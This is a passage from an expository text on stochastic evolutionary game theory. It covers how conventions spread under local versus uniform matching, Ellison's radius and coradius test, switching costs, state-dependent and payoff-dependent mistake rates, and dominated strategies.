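Why doesn't a larger population slow this down? A circle of 10,100 players is like a hundred stretches of 101 players joined end to end. Each stretch produces its own mistakes and starts its own groups, so the A-players don't have to travel from one side of the circle to the other. The time until a given player switches depends on what happens in her part of the circle. (In a population of that size somebody is always making a mistake, so "all-A" has to mean that nearly everyone plays A.)

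Under uniform matching, a switch to A cannot start locally in this way. Forty A-players in a population of 10,101 are less than half of one per cent of everyone's possible opponents, so no other player has any reason to switch to A.

In both models, the exponent is two fifths of the number of people each player may meet. On the circle, nobody will switch from B to A until at least two fifths of her 2k neighbours play A, so the smallest number of mistakes that can start the spread in the running game is 2k × 2/5, rounded up. This equals k for k = 1 to 4. For k = 5 it is 4, because four A-players among ten neighbours make a player indifferent, and she may then switch. At k = 50, where everyone meets everyone, it is 40, the same as for uniform matching. Uniform matching is slow because the number of people each player may meet is as large as the population.

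### How much the starting point still matters

The circle also weakens the influence of history before anyone makes a mistake. Take again the population in which 30 of 101 players start with A. Under uniform matching, those 30 switch to B. If we scatter them at random around a circle with k = 1, some of them will almost certainly be neighbours. Those neighbours will keep playing A, and A will spread from them until everyone plays it instead of B.

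Ellison concludes that historical factors largely determine play in large populations with uniform matching, whereas evolutionary forces may determine the outcome when players interact with small sets of neighbours.

The size of the neighbourhood matters. Suppose each player has twenty neighbours (k = 10) and switches to A only when at least eight of them play it. If players make mistakes 1% of the time, the chance that exactly eight of a given player's neighbours err in the same period is about 1 in 90 billion. That is far more likely than 1 in 10⁵², but a village that met once a day would still wait a very long time. An office worker can easily have twenty colleagues, so the evolutionary prediction's relevance to a real office depends a good deal on how often people there experiment.

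Selection can be fast even if a player sometimes meets distant ones, as long as her meetings are concentrated among those nearby. Weidenholzer mentions a matching rule that lets any two players meet, but halves the probability with each further step between them round the circle. In a large population, a player meets each of her immediate neighbours about a quarter of the time, each of the next two about an eighth of the time, and so on.

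In the running example, a player switches to A only if she meets A-players more than 2/5 of the time. A single mistake can't spread under this rule, because nobody meets the lone A-player more than a quarter of the time. But suppose the two players on either side of a B-player mistakenly play A. She now meets an A-player half the time, so she switches if she reconsiders before they do. A B-player next to this group of three meets an A-player with probability 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16, or 7/16, which is just above 2/5, so she switches too. Two mistakes can therefore be enough for A to spread to everyone, however large the population, even though every player has some chance of meeting every other.

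### A small change in payoffs

If two B-players earned 4.9 each instead of 4, the threshold would rise to about 0.49. Under uniform matching with 101 players, moving from B to A would then take 50 mistakes and moving back would take 51, so A would be selected by a margin of one mistake.

On a circle with k = 1, one mistake would still be enough to start the spread of A, and undoing it would take at least 50. A player with one neighbour playing A and one playing B would earn 2.5 on average from A and 2.45 from B. Because of this small difference, B players at the edge would switch to A, and A would become the convention of the whole population.

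If two B-players earned 5.1 each, B would earn 2.55 against an even split. B would then be the risk-dominant choice, and on the circle a single B-player could convert a population of A-players. A payoff change of 0.2 would therefore reverse the direction of the rapid spread. Under uniform matching, the same change would also reverse the long-run prediction, but the effect would take longer than a human lifetime to appear.

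This makes the local model's prediction stronger but also riskier, because an observer who slightly misjudged the payoffs of a game near the dividing line would confidently predict the wrong convention.

### When everyone reconsiders at once

Inertia has had a minor part so far, but it matters for one awkward case. Suppose k = 1, the number of players is even, and everyone reconsiders in every period. If A-players and B-players alternate round the circle, they go on doing so:

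```
A B A B A B A B
B A B A B A B A
A B A B A B A B
```

Each A-player has two B-neighbours and switches to B, while each B-player has two A-neighbours and switches to A. Because their neighbours switch at the same time, nobody ever matches. Each player's payoff alternates between 2 and 0, an average of 1, whereas any convention would give at least 3. The couple in Fudenberg and Kreps's battle of the sexes similarly failed to meet because both changed their minds at the same moments.

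With an odd number of players, choices can't alternate all the way around the circle, so at least two neighbours must make the same choice. Eventually two neighbours both play A, and A spreads from there.

Larger neighbourhoods have cycles of their own. With k = 2, if everyone reconsiders in every period, two adjacent A-players in a population of B-players don't spread at all:

```
B B B A A B B B
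B B A B B A B B
B B B A A B B B
```

The two A-players go back to B just as the players on either side of them switch to A. The two in the middle then each see two A-players and return to A, while the outer two see none and return to B.

With inertia, neither cycle can last. The alternating pattern breaks when an A-player keeps her choice while the B-player next to her switches, which makes two adjacent A-players. If players reconsider half the time, any given pair of neighbours has a one-in-four chance of doing this each period, so on a circle of any size it will happen somewhere almost immediately. In the second cycle, the A-players may gain a third member or die out, but they can't keep switching back and forth forever.

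Even without inertia, a single mistake can end the alternating pattern. If a player who was about to switch from A to B stays with A by mistake, she and her two neighbours, who have just switched to A, form a row of three A-players, and A spreads. If instead a player who was about to switch to A stays with B, her neighbours still have an A-player on their far side, and the pattern resumes in the next period. Weidenholzer accordingly treats inertia mainly as a way to simplify the analysis without changing the results.

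He also cites a different remedy by Jacques Durieu and Philippe Solal, in which players see only a random sample of what their neighbours did. As in Young's sampling model, differences between the samples break up the cycles, even if everyone reconsiders at once.

### More than two choices

A choice can spread from neighbour to neighbour even when there are more than two choices, provided it is the best response whenever at least half of a player's neighbours make it, whatever the others do. Stephen Morris, Rafael Rob and Hyun Song Shin called such a choice ½-dominant. With two choices, this is the same as risk dominance. With more, a player at the edge of a group making the ½-dominant choice still has group members as half of her neighbours, so she joins them, and the counts of mistakes are the same as with two choices. Ellison later proved that learning selects the ½-dominant convention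 on the circle, again if N exceeds (k+1)².

But a game with three or more choices may not have a ½-dominant one. Ellison observed in 1993 that the circle and uniform matching may then select different conventions. In such games, one can't treat the circle as just a faster way to reach the convention that uniform matching would eventually select.

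## How can the winner and the waiting time be worked out in other models?

On the circle, we can see directly how A spreads and what it would take to stop it. In other models we can count trees, but this soon becomes unmanageable because with ten conventions, each is the root of 100 million trees. The trees also show only which states are stochastically stable, not how long a population takes to reach them. Ellison (2000), in *Basins of Attraction, Long-Run Stochastic Stability …*, showed that comparing two numbers can often answer both questions.

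### Hard to leave, easy to reach

The two numbers describe a convention, or any other set of states that a population never leaves without a mistake. The basin of attraction of such a set contains every state from which the population is certain to end up in the set if nobody makes another mistake. In the running example with 101 players and uniform matching, the basin of all-A contains every state with at least 42 A-players, and the basin of all-B contains every state with at most 39. With 40 or 41 A-players, some players are indifferent and the population could end up in either convention, so these states belong to neither basin.

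The radius R of a set is the smallest number of mistakes that can take the population from the set to a state outside its basin. The coradius CR is the smallest number of mistakes that can take the population into the set from the worst starting point, which is the state from which the most mistakes are needed. In the running game, all-A has a radius of 60 and a coradius of 40, and all-B has a radius of 40 and a coradius of 60.

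Ellison proved that if a set's radius R is larger than its coradius CR, the set contains every stochastically stable state, and the expected wait to reach it is at most of order ε^(−CR). In Young's example about property in marriage, joint ownership has a radius of 3/8 and a coradius of 1/4, measured in shares of one sex, so we can tell that it is stochastically stable without comparing nine trees.

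### Why the comparison works

Norman (2003), in *Step-by-Step Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations*, sets out the main step of the proof, which is to choose a state outside the set, such as all-B when the set is all-A, and divide the population's history into round trips from all-B to all-A and back.

From any state, some route to all-A requires no more than CR mistakes, so the population keeps getting chances of order ε^CR or better to get there. The journey therefore takes at most about ε^(−CR) periods, and the population can't spend longer than that at all-B on the way. Once it reaches all-A, it stays in or near it for about ε^(−R) periods, since it needs R mistakes to leave the basin.

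The ratio of time spent at all-B to time spent at all-A is therefore at most of order ε^(R−CR). If R is larger than CR, this ratio goes to zero as mistakes become rare. In the running game, this bound is of order ε²⁰, which agrees with the exact calculation for players who reconsider one at a time.

### From mouse to bat

The coradius can greatly overstate the wait if the population can pause on the way. *Rapid Evolution under Inertia* (Norman 2007) quotes an example of Ellison's in which a mouse evolves into a bat, and growing a wing takes ten separate mutations. Suppose each mutation has a one-in-a-million chance of occurring in a generation. If an animal with part of a wing can't survive, all ten have to occur in the same generation, and the wait is of order 10⁶⁰ generations.

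If the intermediate animals survive as well as mice do, the mutations can occur one at a time. Even if each mutation is as likely to be reversed as followed by the next, the bat appears after about 55 million generations on average.

Ellison's modified coradius, CR\*, takes account of such pauses. For each route to the set, we count the mistakes and subtract the radius of every resting place between the start and the end. We find the lowest result from each starting point, and CR\* is the highest of these. The nine intermediate animals each have a radius of 1, so the modified coradius of the bat is 10 − 9 = 1. Ellison's theorem also holds with CR\* in place of CR, and since CR\* is never larger, it covers more cases and gives a better bound on the wait.

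We can subtract the radius because a population eventually leaves a resting place, after about ε^(−R) periods, where R is the resting place's radius. If going forward takes no more mistakes than leaving in any other direction, the population has a reasonable chance of going forward each time it leaves, so the pause doesn't increase the order of the wait. If going forward takes two more mistakes than the easiest way out, those two remain after the subtraction.

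### Growing block by block

*Symbiosis emergence and abandonment in nature* (2025) points out that the modified coradius is most useful in models with many resting places. Ellison's example is a lattice, a grid whose opposite edges join up so that every player has four neighbours (above, below, left and right). In the running game, a player on the lattice chooses A if at least two of her neighbours play it, because two of four is above the threshold of 2/5 and one of four is below it.

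Here is part of a lattice at four moments:

```
B B B B B     B B B B B     B B B B B     B B B B B
B A B B B     B A A B B     B A A A B     B A A A B
B B A B B     B A A B B     B A A B B     B A A A B
B B B B B     B B B B B     B B B B B     B B B B B
```

In the first picture, two diagonal neighbours have chosen A by mistake. Two B-players are each next to both of them. If these B-players reconsider soon enough, they switch to A, which produces the square in the second picture. If players reconsider half the time, about one diagonal pair in seven grows into a square.

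A group like this would keep growing on the circle, but on the lattice it stops because each B-player beside the square has only one A-neighbour. The A-players don't switch either, since each has two A-neighbours. Weidenholzer notes that very many arrangements exist in which nobody switches, because the blocks can differ in size, shape and position. Unlike on the circle, A and B can therefore coexist until somebody makes another mistake.

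In the third picture, a player beside the square has chosen A by mistake. The player below her now has two A-neighbours and switches, which gives the larger block in the fourth picture. One mistake beside any block can add a whole row or column to it. When the A-players fill a complete row and column of the lattice, the B-players in the corners where they cross each have two A-neighbours, so A spreads to everyone without further mistakes.

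On a lattice of ten rows and ten columns, nine simultaneous mistakes along a diagonal could turn all-B into all-A without a pause, and no smaller total is enough, so the coradius is 9. Expanding A block by block takes 16 mistakes, two for the first square and 14 to enlarge it. But the population rests at 14 blocks on the way, each with a radius of 1, so the modified coradius is 16 − 14 = 2. If players err one time in a hundred, using the modified coradius lowers the bound on the wait from order 10¹⁸ to order 10⁴, even though the block-by-block route involves more mistakes. The wait remains of order ε^(−2) on a larger lattice.

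Leaving all-A is much harder. As long as one complete row and one complete column of A-players remain, each player in them has at least two A-neighbours and keeps playing A. Leaving therefore requires a mistake in every row or in every column, which takes at least ten mistakes. All-A is thus the only stochastically stable state.

### When the circle and the crowd disagree

The same test shows how the matching rule can change the prediction in games with more than two choices. *The Evolution of Conventions* (Young, 1993) is the source of the following game, which Weidenholzer uses as an example:

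| | Other plays A | Other plays B | Other plays C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Plays A** | 8, 8 | 5, 5 | 0, 0 |
| **Plays B** | 5, 5 | 7, 7 | 5, 0 |
| **Plays C** | 0, 0 | 0, 5 | 6, 6 |

A is risk-dominant when compared with B alone or with C alone. But if half of a player's opponents play A and half play C, she earns 4 from A, 3 from C and 5 from B. Players who choose C by mistake can therefore lead A-players to switch to B.

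With 101 players and uniform matching, 38 players choosing C by mistake are enough to move the population from A to B, whereas 60 would have to choose B by mistake. The remaining A-players then switch to B because they expect 5 from B and 4.96 from A. Moving from C to B takes only 13 mistakes, so the coradius of all-B is 38. Its radius is 40, the number of players who must choose A by mistake to upset it. The radius exceeds the coradius by only two mistakes, but that is enough to make all-B stochastically stable.

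Now put the players on a circle with one neighbour on each side. A player with one A-neighbour and one B-neighbour earns 6.5 on average from A and 6 from B, so a single A-player can convert a population of B-players. She can also convert a population of C-players, as long as she keeps playing A for the first few periods:

```
C C C C A C C C C
C C C B A B C C C
C C B B A B B C C
C B B A A A B B C
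```

Her neighbours each have one A-neighbour and one C-neighbour, so they switch to B. The players beyond them then switch to B too. After that, her neighbours each have one A-neighbour and one B-neighbour, and they switch to A. B spreads around the circle with A following behind it.

All-A therefore has a coradius of 1. Its radius is at least 2. If one person in a population of A-players chooses C by mistake, her neighbours may switch to B, and she may then join them, but the players at the edges of this group go back to A and the group disappears. A is stochastically stable on this circle, whereas B is stochastically stable under uniform matching, where 38 C-players affect everyone's choice. Each C-player on the circle directly affects only her two neighbours.

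This kind of disagreement can't happen if the game has a ½-dominant choice, which is the best response whenever at least half of a player's opponents make it. Under uniform matching in a large enough population, mistakes by fewer than half of the players can establish such a choice, while upsetting it takes mistakes by more than half. The choice spreads along the circle, and it also grows block by block on the lattice, where two of a player's four neighbours are enough to make her switch to it.

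Young's game has no ½-dominant choice. If an A-player earned 3 instead of 0 when she met a C-player, A would be ½-dominant. With uniform matching, it would then take 40 mistakes to reach all-A and 60 to leave it, as in the running game. Learning would therefore select all-A both in the crowd and on the circle.

Alós-Ferrer and Weidenholzer (2007), in *Partial bandwagon effects and local interactions*, found that a choice that is risk-dominant against each of the others separately is always selected in their local model if the game has three choices, but not necessarily if it has more. So in games with more than three choices, comparing them two at a time isn't always enough to find the winner, even with local interaction.

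### Where the test falls short

Ellison describes the result as "not universally powerful". A set can contain all the stochastically stable states even if its radius is smaller than its modified coradius. Suppose there are three conventions, X, Y and Z, and the population can move between them with these numbers of mistakes:

| From | To X | To Y | To Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| **X** | – | 4 | 10 |
| **Y** | 3 | – | 1 |
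| **Z** | 10 | 3 | – |

A tree rooted at Z takes at least 5 mistakes, compared with 6 for X and 7 for Y, so Z is stochastically stable. But the test doesn't select Z, because its radius of 3 is smaller than its modified coradius of 4. The radius understates how persistent Z is. Three mistakes can take the population from Z to Y, but from there it will usually return to Z, which takes one mistake, rather than continue to X, which takes three. The modified coradius accounts for pauses on the way into a set, but the radius doesn't account for a population that leaves and soon comes back.

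The test still rules out Y here, because X and Z taken as one set have a radius of 3 and a modified coradius of 1. We then have to compare trees to choose between X and Z. In many models the test is enough on its own, and *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games* (2026) applies it to players who care about risk as well as average payoffs.

Ellison's bound on the wait gives only an order of magnitude. The constants it omits can be very large, as they are in the running game under uniform matching. The theorem also doesn't determine how a population divides its time if several states are stochastically stable. Levine and Modica worked out how populations move between such states, and how likely each state is relative to the others, in *Dynamics in stochastic evolutionary models* (2016). One of their examples is the fall of China's Qing dynasty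 and the communists' later rise to power.

### When switching is costly

None of the models so far includes a cost of switching, such as the effort of learning a new keyboard layout. In his 2007 paper, Norman shows that such costs can reduce the order of the wait under uniform matching, although one might expect them to slow a population down. They do this by creating new states in which the population can rest.

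Suppose that changing one's choice in the running game lowers one's payoff by 1. If a share q of the others play A, then A earns 5q − 2 more than B. When q is between 0.2 and 0.6, the difference is at most 1, so nobody gains by switching in either direction. With 101 players who all start at B, about 20 have to choose A by mistake at the same time to bring the population into this range. After that, anyone who switches to A by mistake keeps playing it, because switching back would not gain them more than they lose by changing. Mistakes can then accumulate one by one until about 60 people play A and the rest gain by switching to it.

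The total number of mistakes rises from 40 to about 60, but only about 20 have to coincide, so the order of the wait falls from ε^(−40) to about ε^(−20). Norman proves a similar result for most games in which players get nothing unless they match. The radius of all-A also falls, from 60 to about 40, but stays well above 20, so the prediction doesn't change. The wait is still hopelessly long, because with one mistake in a hundred choices, ε^(−20) is 10⁴⁰ periods.

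Switching costs matter more on the circle, because they can stop A from spreading. Jiang and Weidenholzer (2016), in *Local Interactions under Switching Costs*, found that the prediction can change back and forth as the cost rises. The table applies their results to the running game with 101 players and one neighbour on each side:

| Switching cost | Mistakes needed to leave all-B | Mistakes needed to leave all-A | Stochastically stable |
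|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.5 | 1 | At least 50 | All-A |
| Above 0.5, up to 2 | 2 | 2 | All-A and all-B |
| Above 2, up to 3 | 1 | 2 | All-A |
| Above 3 | 1 | 1 | All-A, all-B and every mixture |

A B-player at the edge of a group of A-players gains 0.5 by switching to A, so she stays with B if switching costs more than that. Two adjacent players of either convention can then survive among players of the other, and single mistakes can enlarge such a pair until it covers the circle. The population therefore spends a lasting share of its time at B, the better-paying convention, which it doesn't do without switching costs.

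If the switching cost is between 2 and 3, a lone A-player among B-players won't switch back to B, so one mistake is enough to start the move towards A. A lone B-player among A-players still switches back, because doing so gains 3. If the cost is above 3, players switch only by mistake.

Much of this instability comes from having very few neighbours, because the number of mistakes must be a whole number. If each player has three or more neighbours on each side and the circle is large enough, all-A is the only prediction in the running game for any switching cost up to 3. Jiang and Weidenholzer nonetheless see the changing predictions as a possible weakness of the circle model.

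### When people make fewer mistakes over time

If mistakes are experiments, people may make fewer of them as they gain experience. But if they stop experimenting too quickly, the population can get stuck in the wrong convention. In *On the occupation measure of evolution models with vanishing mutations*, Benaïm, Bravo and Faure (2026) worked out what rate of decline is slow enough. Suppose the mistake rate in period n is n^(−a). The share of time spent in each state then approaches the usual long-run prediction if 2a times a number called the energy barrier is less than 1. Roughly, this barrier measures the hardest climb between any two states, and it is never larger than the smallest coradius of any convention.

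In the running game with 101 players and uniform matching, the smallest coradius is 40, so the result applies if a is below 1/80. The number of periods then has to grow by a factor of more than 10²⁴ for the mistake rate to halve. On the circle with one neighbour on each side, the smallest coradius is 1, so the result applies if a is below 1/2. The mistake rate can then halve each time the number of periods grows by a little more than a factor of four.

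## Does the prediction survive a different account of mistakes?

The counts so far assume that all mistakes are equally likely, whoever makes them and whatever the rest of the population is doing. With 101 players and uniform matching, A wins because leaving all-B takes 40 mistakes and leaving all-A takes 60. But if players make mistakes more often in all-A than in all-B, the 60 mistakes can be more likely than the 40. Bergin and Lipman (1996), in *Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations*, proved that if the mistake rate may differ between states of the population, rare mistakes can select any strict equilibrium.

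They had practical reasons to doubt that the rates are equal. If mistakes are experiments, people at all-B have little reason to experiment, because they already earn 4, the highest payoff in the running example. People at all-A might well experiment in the hope of reaching B. If mistakes are slips in calculation, people should make more of them in complicated situations.

### Sixty common mistakes against forty rare ones

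Suppose people make mistakes with probability ε at all-A and ε² at all-B. The 60 mistakes that overturn all-A then have a probability of order ε⁶⁰, and the 40 that overturn all-B have a probability of order ε⁸⁰. All-B is therefore harder to leave, and as ε shrinks the population spends nearly all its time there. If the probability of a mistake at all-B is ε^α, the 40 mistakes have a probability of order ε^(40α), so all-B is harder to leave once α exceeds 3/2. Bergin and Lipman get the same figure for large populations in their own game, which also has a threshold of 2/5.

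Weidenholzer says that in the case of ε and ε², people at A err twice as often, but the gap is usually much wider. When ε is 1/100, they err a hundred times as often. If they erred only twice as often, A would still win in the limit, because their 60 mistakes would have a chance of order 2⁶⁰ε⁶⁰, which becomes negligible beside ε⁴⁰ as ε shrinks. Bergin and Lipman note that the same holds for any fixed multiple.

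This makes the prediction hard to apply, because the same pair of observed rates can fit both patterns. Suppose people at A make a mistake one time in 10 and people at B one time in 100. The second rate is the square of the first, and also a tenth of it. The table shows what happens if both rates then fall, assuming the 101 players reconsider one at a time.

| Mistake rate at A | Mistake rate at B | Pattern | Where the population spends more time |
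|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 1/100 | Either | Near all-B, by a factor of about 10¹⁸ |
| 1/1,000 | 1/1,000,000 | B's rate is the square of A's | Near all-B, by about 10⁶⁰ |
| 1/1,000 | 1/10,000 | B's rate is a tenth of A's | Near all-A, by about 10²⁰ |

In a real population, the actual error rates matter more than the limit. If people at B err one time in 100, A keeps its advantage only if people at A err less than about one time in 20.

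### Why any convention can win

The idea of the proof can be seen with two conventions. Give every mixed state some small mistake rate, and let the rates at all-A and all-B add up to a small fixed total. If the rate at all-A is zero, nobody errs there, so the population eventually reaches all-A and stays. If the rate at all-B is zero, the population ends up at all-B. As we shift the total from one convention to the other, the share of time spent at all-A changes continuously, so it passes through every value between 0 and 1. This works however small the total is. With more than two conventions, Bergin and Lipman need a fixed-point theorem to show that every division of time is possible.

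The theorem assumes very little about how mistakes affect play. Without mistakes, the population must follow the original learning rule. When every state has a positive mistake rate, the population must be able to get from any state to any other. The mistake rate in a state may affect only the moves out of that state. Under these conditions, suitable rates can produce any long-run pattern that was possible without mistakes, including one in which the population spends 70 per cent of its time at all-A and 30 per cent at all-B. Mistakes therefore narrow the prediction only if there are limits on how their rates vary.

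Bergin and Lipman objected to what they called the "model-less" treatment of mistakes, but they did not conclude that the whole approach was futile. They asked for an explanation of why people make mistakes, from which one could derive the mistake rates.

### What a mistake costs

One natural restriction is that people are less likely to make mistakes that lower their payoff more. In the logit response, which Blume brought into this literature, the odds of choosing A over B are exp(Δ/η) to 1, where Δ is A's current payoff minus B's and η is the level of noise. As η shrinks, the player gets closer to always playing a best response.

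In the running game, a player who abandons all-B alone loses 2, and one who abandons all-A alone loses 3. When η is 1/2, players err about one time in 56 at all-B and one time in 404 at all-A. As the noise falls, the error rate at all-A approaches the rate at all-B raised to the power 3/2. The two rates shrink at different speeds, as in Bergin and Lipman's example, but here the difference favours A.

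A player also loses less from later mistakes than from earlier ones. Once 20 of her 100 possible opponents have moved from B to A, she loses only 1 by joining them. The losses from the 40 mistakes that lead out of all-B total 41, and those from the 60 that lead out of all-A total 91.5. These shrinking losses shorten the wait for all-A, which grows like exp(41/η) as the noise shrinks, compared with exp(80/η) if every loss were as large as the first. Under uniform matching, however, the wait still grows exponentially with population size.

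Van Damme and Weibull (2002), in *Evolution in Games with Endogenous Mistake Probabilities*, let players choose how careful to be. Avoiding mistakes takes effort (the "control cost"), so a player weighs this effort against the payoff she might lose. Players therefore make mistakes less often in the risk-dominant equilibrium, where they have more to lose. *Evolution with Endogenous Mutations* (2005) attributes this result to the players' attention to payoff losses rather than to the control costs.

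Random shocks to payoffs have a similar effect. In *Large Deviations and Stochastic Stability in the Small Noise Double Limit, I*, Sandholm and Staudigl (2014) compare such rules by the "unlikelihood" of a bad choice, which is how fast its probability vanishes as the noise falls. Under the logit response, a choice's unlikelihood equals the loss it brings. With independent, normally distributed payoff shocks, it is proportional to the square of the loss. In a large population, we can measure how hard it is to leave an equilibrium by adding up the unlikelihoods along the way. By this measure, leaving all-A in the running game is 1.5 times as hard as leaving all-B when all mistakes are equally likely, 2.25 times as hard under the logit response, and about 3.4 times as hard with normal shocks.

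Blume found that all these rules agree because only payoff differences affect a player's choice. She is as likely to choose A by mistake when B is better by 0.5 as she is to choose B by mistake when A is better by 0.5. In the running game with 101 players, B is better by 0.5 when 30 of the others play A, and A is better by 0.5 when 50 do. The pull towards B in the first situation exactly offsets the pull towards A in the second. Every number of A-players from 0 to 80 pairs off in this way around the threshold of 40. The numbers from 81 to 100 have no counterpart, and at each of them A is better by more than 2. A therefore wins however the probability of a mistake depends on the payoff lost, as long as the better choice is always more likely.

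A rule that makes one choice a more likely mistake than the other, even when both mistakes lose the same amount, will select a different convention in some game. But Blume shows that this bias matters in the limit only if it grows without bound as players approach best response, so a fixed multiple, such as erring ten times as often at A, makes no difference in the limit.

Blume's condition is attractive because it makes the names of the choices irrelevant, but it rules out Bergin and Lipman's contented experimenter by assumption. Blume's players consider what they would lose by switching, which is more at A, whereas the contented experimenter considers whether she is satisfied with what she has, and people earn more at B. Even if satisfaction does govern experiments, its effect must be strong enough for B to be selected. Suppose the probability of an experiment falls exponentially with a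 person's current payoff, which is 4 at all-B and 3 at all-A. The exponent α is then 4/3, which is below 3/2, so A is still selected. If two B-players earned 4.5 each, α would be 3/2 and the threshold would rise to about 0.45, so B would be selected even though A was still risk-dominant.

In the extreme case, people deviate only when they hope to move everyone to a convention they would prefer. In the running game, nobody at all-B has this motive, so a population that reached all-B would never leave it. These people would look further ahead than the best-response rule allows, but so would anyone who experiments to learn.

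Even rules that satisfy Blume's condition can give different predictions in small groups. Suppose four people all meet one another, and each prefers A only if at least two of the other three play it. Two mistakes can then overturn either convention. If all mistakes are equally likely, both conventions are stochastically stable. Under the logit response, only all-A is stochastically stable, because players lose more payoff in the two mistakes that lead out of it. Blume gives similar examples with local interaction, where rounding matters because each player has few neighbours. He also shows that the logit response selects the risk-dominant convention in two-choice coordination games on any network.

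### A longer fuse, but the same fire

Lee, Szeidl and Valentinyi, in *Contagion and State Dependent Mutations*, defend the prediction without restricting the reasons for mistakes. They show that with local interaction, for any given pattern of mistake rates, only the risk-dominant equilibrium survives once the population is large enough. The table applies their argument to the case in which A-players err at rate ε and B-players at rate ε², so each mistake by a B-player counts as two.

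| Players | Who meets whom | Cost of leaving all-B | Cost of leaving all-A | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | Everyone | 80 | 60 | B |
| 1,001 | Everyone | 800 | 600 | B |
| 101 | Circle, k = 1 | 2 | At least 50 | A |
| 101 | Circle, k = 2 | 4 | At least 33 | A |
| 1,001 | Circle, k = 2 | 4 | At least 333 | A |

Under uniform matching, enlarging the population raises the number of mistakes needed to leave all-A and all-B in the same proportion, so it doesn't help A. On the circle, it raises only the number needed to leave all-A. Even if B-players made mistakes at rate ε¹⁰, 63 players would be enough for A to be selected on a circle with k = 2.

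This doesn't contradict Bergin and Lipman, who fix the population and then choose the mistake rates. On a circle of 101 players with k = 1, B would win if B-players made mistakes at rate ε⁶⁰. With ε = 1/100, that is one mistake in 10¹²⁰ choices, which seems implausibly rare for real people.

Rarer mistakes at B delay the spread of A. With k = 1 and ε = 1/100, a B-player errs once in 10,000 periods, so on a circle of 101 players someone errs about once in a hundred periods, which is still a short wait. But if B-players never err, contagion cannot start.

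The prediction may not need mistakes if a few people play A to begin with. Blume (1993), in *The Statistical Mechanics of Best-Response Strategy Revision*, studied players on a grid who reconsider one at a time, in random order, and always play a best response. Suppose one A-neighbour out of four is enough to make a player choose A, a lower threshold than in the running game. A lone A-player then has a four in five chance of converting everyone, because she and her four neighbours are equally likely to reconsider first and A disappears only if she goes first. If a neighbour goes first, the two of them keep each other at A and it spreads. On a circle with k = 1, the same reasoning applies to the running game and gives a chance of two in three. Differences in what people play at the start can thus replace mistakes, but only if somebody starts with A.

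### A choice that nobody should make

The second objection concerns what people do by mistake. In *Long-run equilibria with dominated strategies*, Kim and Wong (2010) proved that adding one choice to a game can make any of its strict equilibria the unique long-run prediction. Every original choice strictly dominates the new one, giving a higher payoff whatever the opponent does, so a player who reasoned about the game would discard the new choice immediately.

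Weidenholzer illustrates this by adding a choice C to the running game, where W is a large number:

| | Other plays A | Other plays B | Other plays C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Plays A** | 3, 3 | 2, 0 | −2W, −3W |
| **Plays B** | 0, 2 | 4, 4 | −W, −3W |
| **Plays C** | −3W, −2W | −3W, −W | −3W, −3W |

C is terrible for the person who plays it and for anyone who meets her, but an A-player loses twice as much as a B-player from meeting her. Suppose 101 players are at all-A under uniform matching, with W = 300, and one of them plays C by mistake. Everyone else now faces 99 A-players and one C-player. On average, A earns (297 − 600)/100, or −3.03, and B earns −300/100, or −3. B is slightly better, so people start switching to it, and each switch makes B more attractive. If enough of them reconsider before the C-player does, the population ends up at all-B.

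A single mistake can therefore move the population from all-A to all-B, so the wait for all-B is short. Playing C does not help A displace B, so leaving all-B still takes 40 mistakes, and mistakes now select B.

A larger population needs a larger W, because the harm from one C-player has to outweigh what an A-player gains from everyone else. With uniform matching, W must exceed three times the number of other A-players she can meet. One objection to the example is that nobody would choose to lose 900 in a game whose ordinary payoffs are 4 or less. The logit response supports this objection and still selects A, because a player who switches to C at all-A loses 903, whereas the losses from the 60 ordinary mistakes that lead to all-B total 91.5.

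That defence works only because C hurts the person who plays it. Suppose that C instead gives her a payoff of −0.01 against an A-player, 1.99 against a B-player and −601 against another C-player, while the people she meets suffer as before. Both A and B still strictly dominate C, but playing C at all-A now lowers her payoff by only 3.01. The logit response again selects B, because one mistake with this fairly small loss can lead to all-B, while leaving all-B still requires a total loss of 41. Under the logit response, the probability of a mistake depends on how much the person who makes it loses, however much it harms everyone else.

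On a circle the harm stays local. With k = 1 and W = 300, the mistake affects only the two people next to the C-player:

```
A A A A C A A A A
A A A B C B A A A
A A A B B B A A A
A A A A B A A A A
```

Her neighbours switch to B, and she joins them when she reconsiders. The group of B-players then shrinks from its edges as usual. Overturning all-A now requires a mistake in every run of four players, which means at least 26 mistakes on a circle of 101 players. Without C, it would take about twice as many. A single A-player can still convert a population of B-players, so the prediction is still A.

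Weidenholzer (2012), in *Long-run equilibria, dominated strategies, and local interactions*, shows that this protection extends to larger neighbourhoods and to the lattice, provided that interaction is sufficiently local. The protection can fail when neighbourhoods are too large. With 101 players and k = 36, one C-player has 72 neighbours. If they all switch to B, only 28 A-players remain, and each has only 27 A-players among her 72 neighbours. That is below two fifths, so they switch as well, and a single mistake has again overturned all-A.

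### Which limit comes first

In these arguments, mistakes become rare, the population becomes large, and time becomes long. The usual method is to fix the population size, find the long-run distribution, let the mistake rate go to zero, and only then let the population grow. Sandholm and Staudigl call this the small noise double limit. It lets them replace a very large counting problem with a continuous one, which is useful because payoff-dependent mistakes are hard to analyse when there are more than two choices.

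In the running game with equal mistake rates, the population spends ((1−ε)/ε)^((N−1)/5) times as long at all-A as at all-B. This ratio grows whether we make mistakes rarer or the population larger, so it doesn't matter which we do first. With unequal rates, the order can determine which equilibrium is selected. Suppose again that people at A err ten times as often as people at B. If we fix the population at any reasonable size and let both rates go to zero, A is selected. If we keep the rates at 1/10 and 1/100 and enlarge the population, B is selected, and its advantage grows with the population. The population spends about 10¹⁸ times as long near B as near A with 101 players, and about 10¹⁸⁴ times as long with 1,001.

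Even when mistake rates are equal, the result depends on whether the population or the time span is made large first. In a very large population chance nearly averages out, so over any fixed stretch of time the share of A-players follows an almost predictable path. If everyone errs one time in ten, a population that starts with less than two fifths at A moves towards 10 per cent, and one that starts with more moves towards 90 per cent. Both end points are stable. Blume warns that economists who study the long run with an equation for this average motion will miss the selection between them. Adding a small random term to the equation may not fix this. He reports examples in which a standard approximation of this kind selects the risk-dominated equilibrium, although the finite population it approximates would spend most of its time at the other one.

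## Which networks let a convention spread, and how quickly?

In the running game, A can spread around a circle from one or two players without further mistakes, but on a lattice where each player has four neighbours, it stops at the edge of a block. Few real populations are arranged in either way. In *Contagion*, Morris (2000) asked which properties of a network allow a choice to spread by best responses alone.

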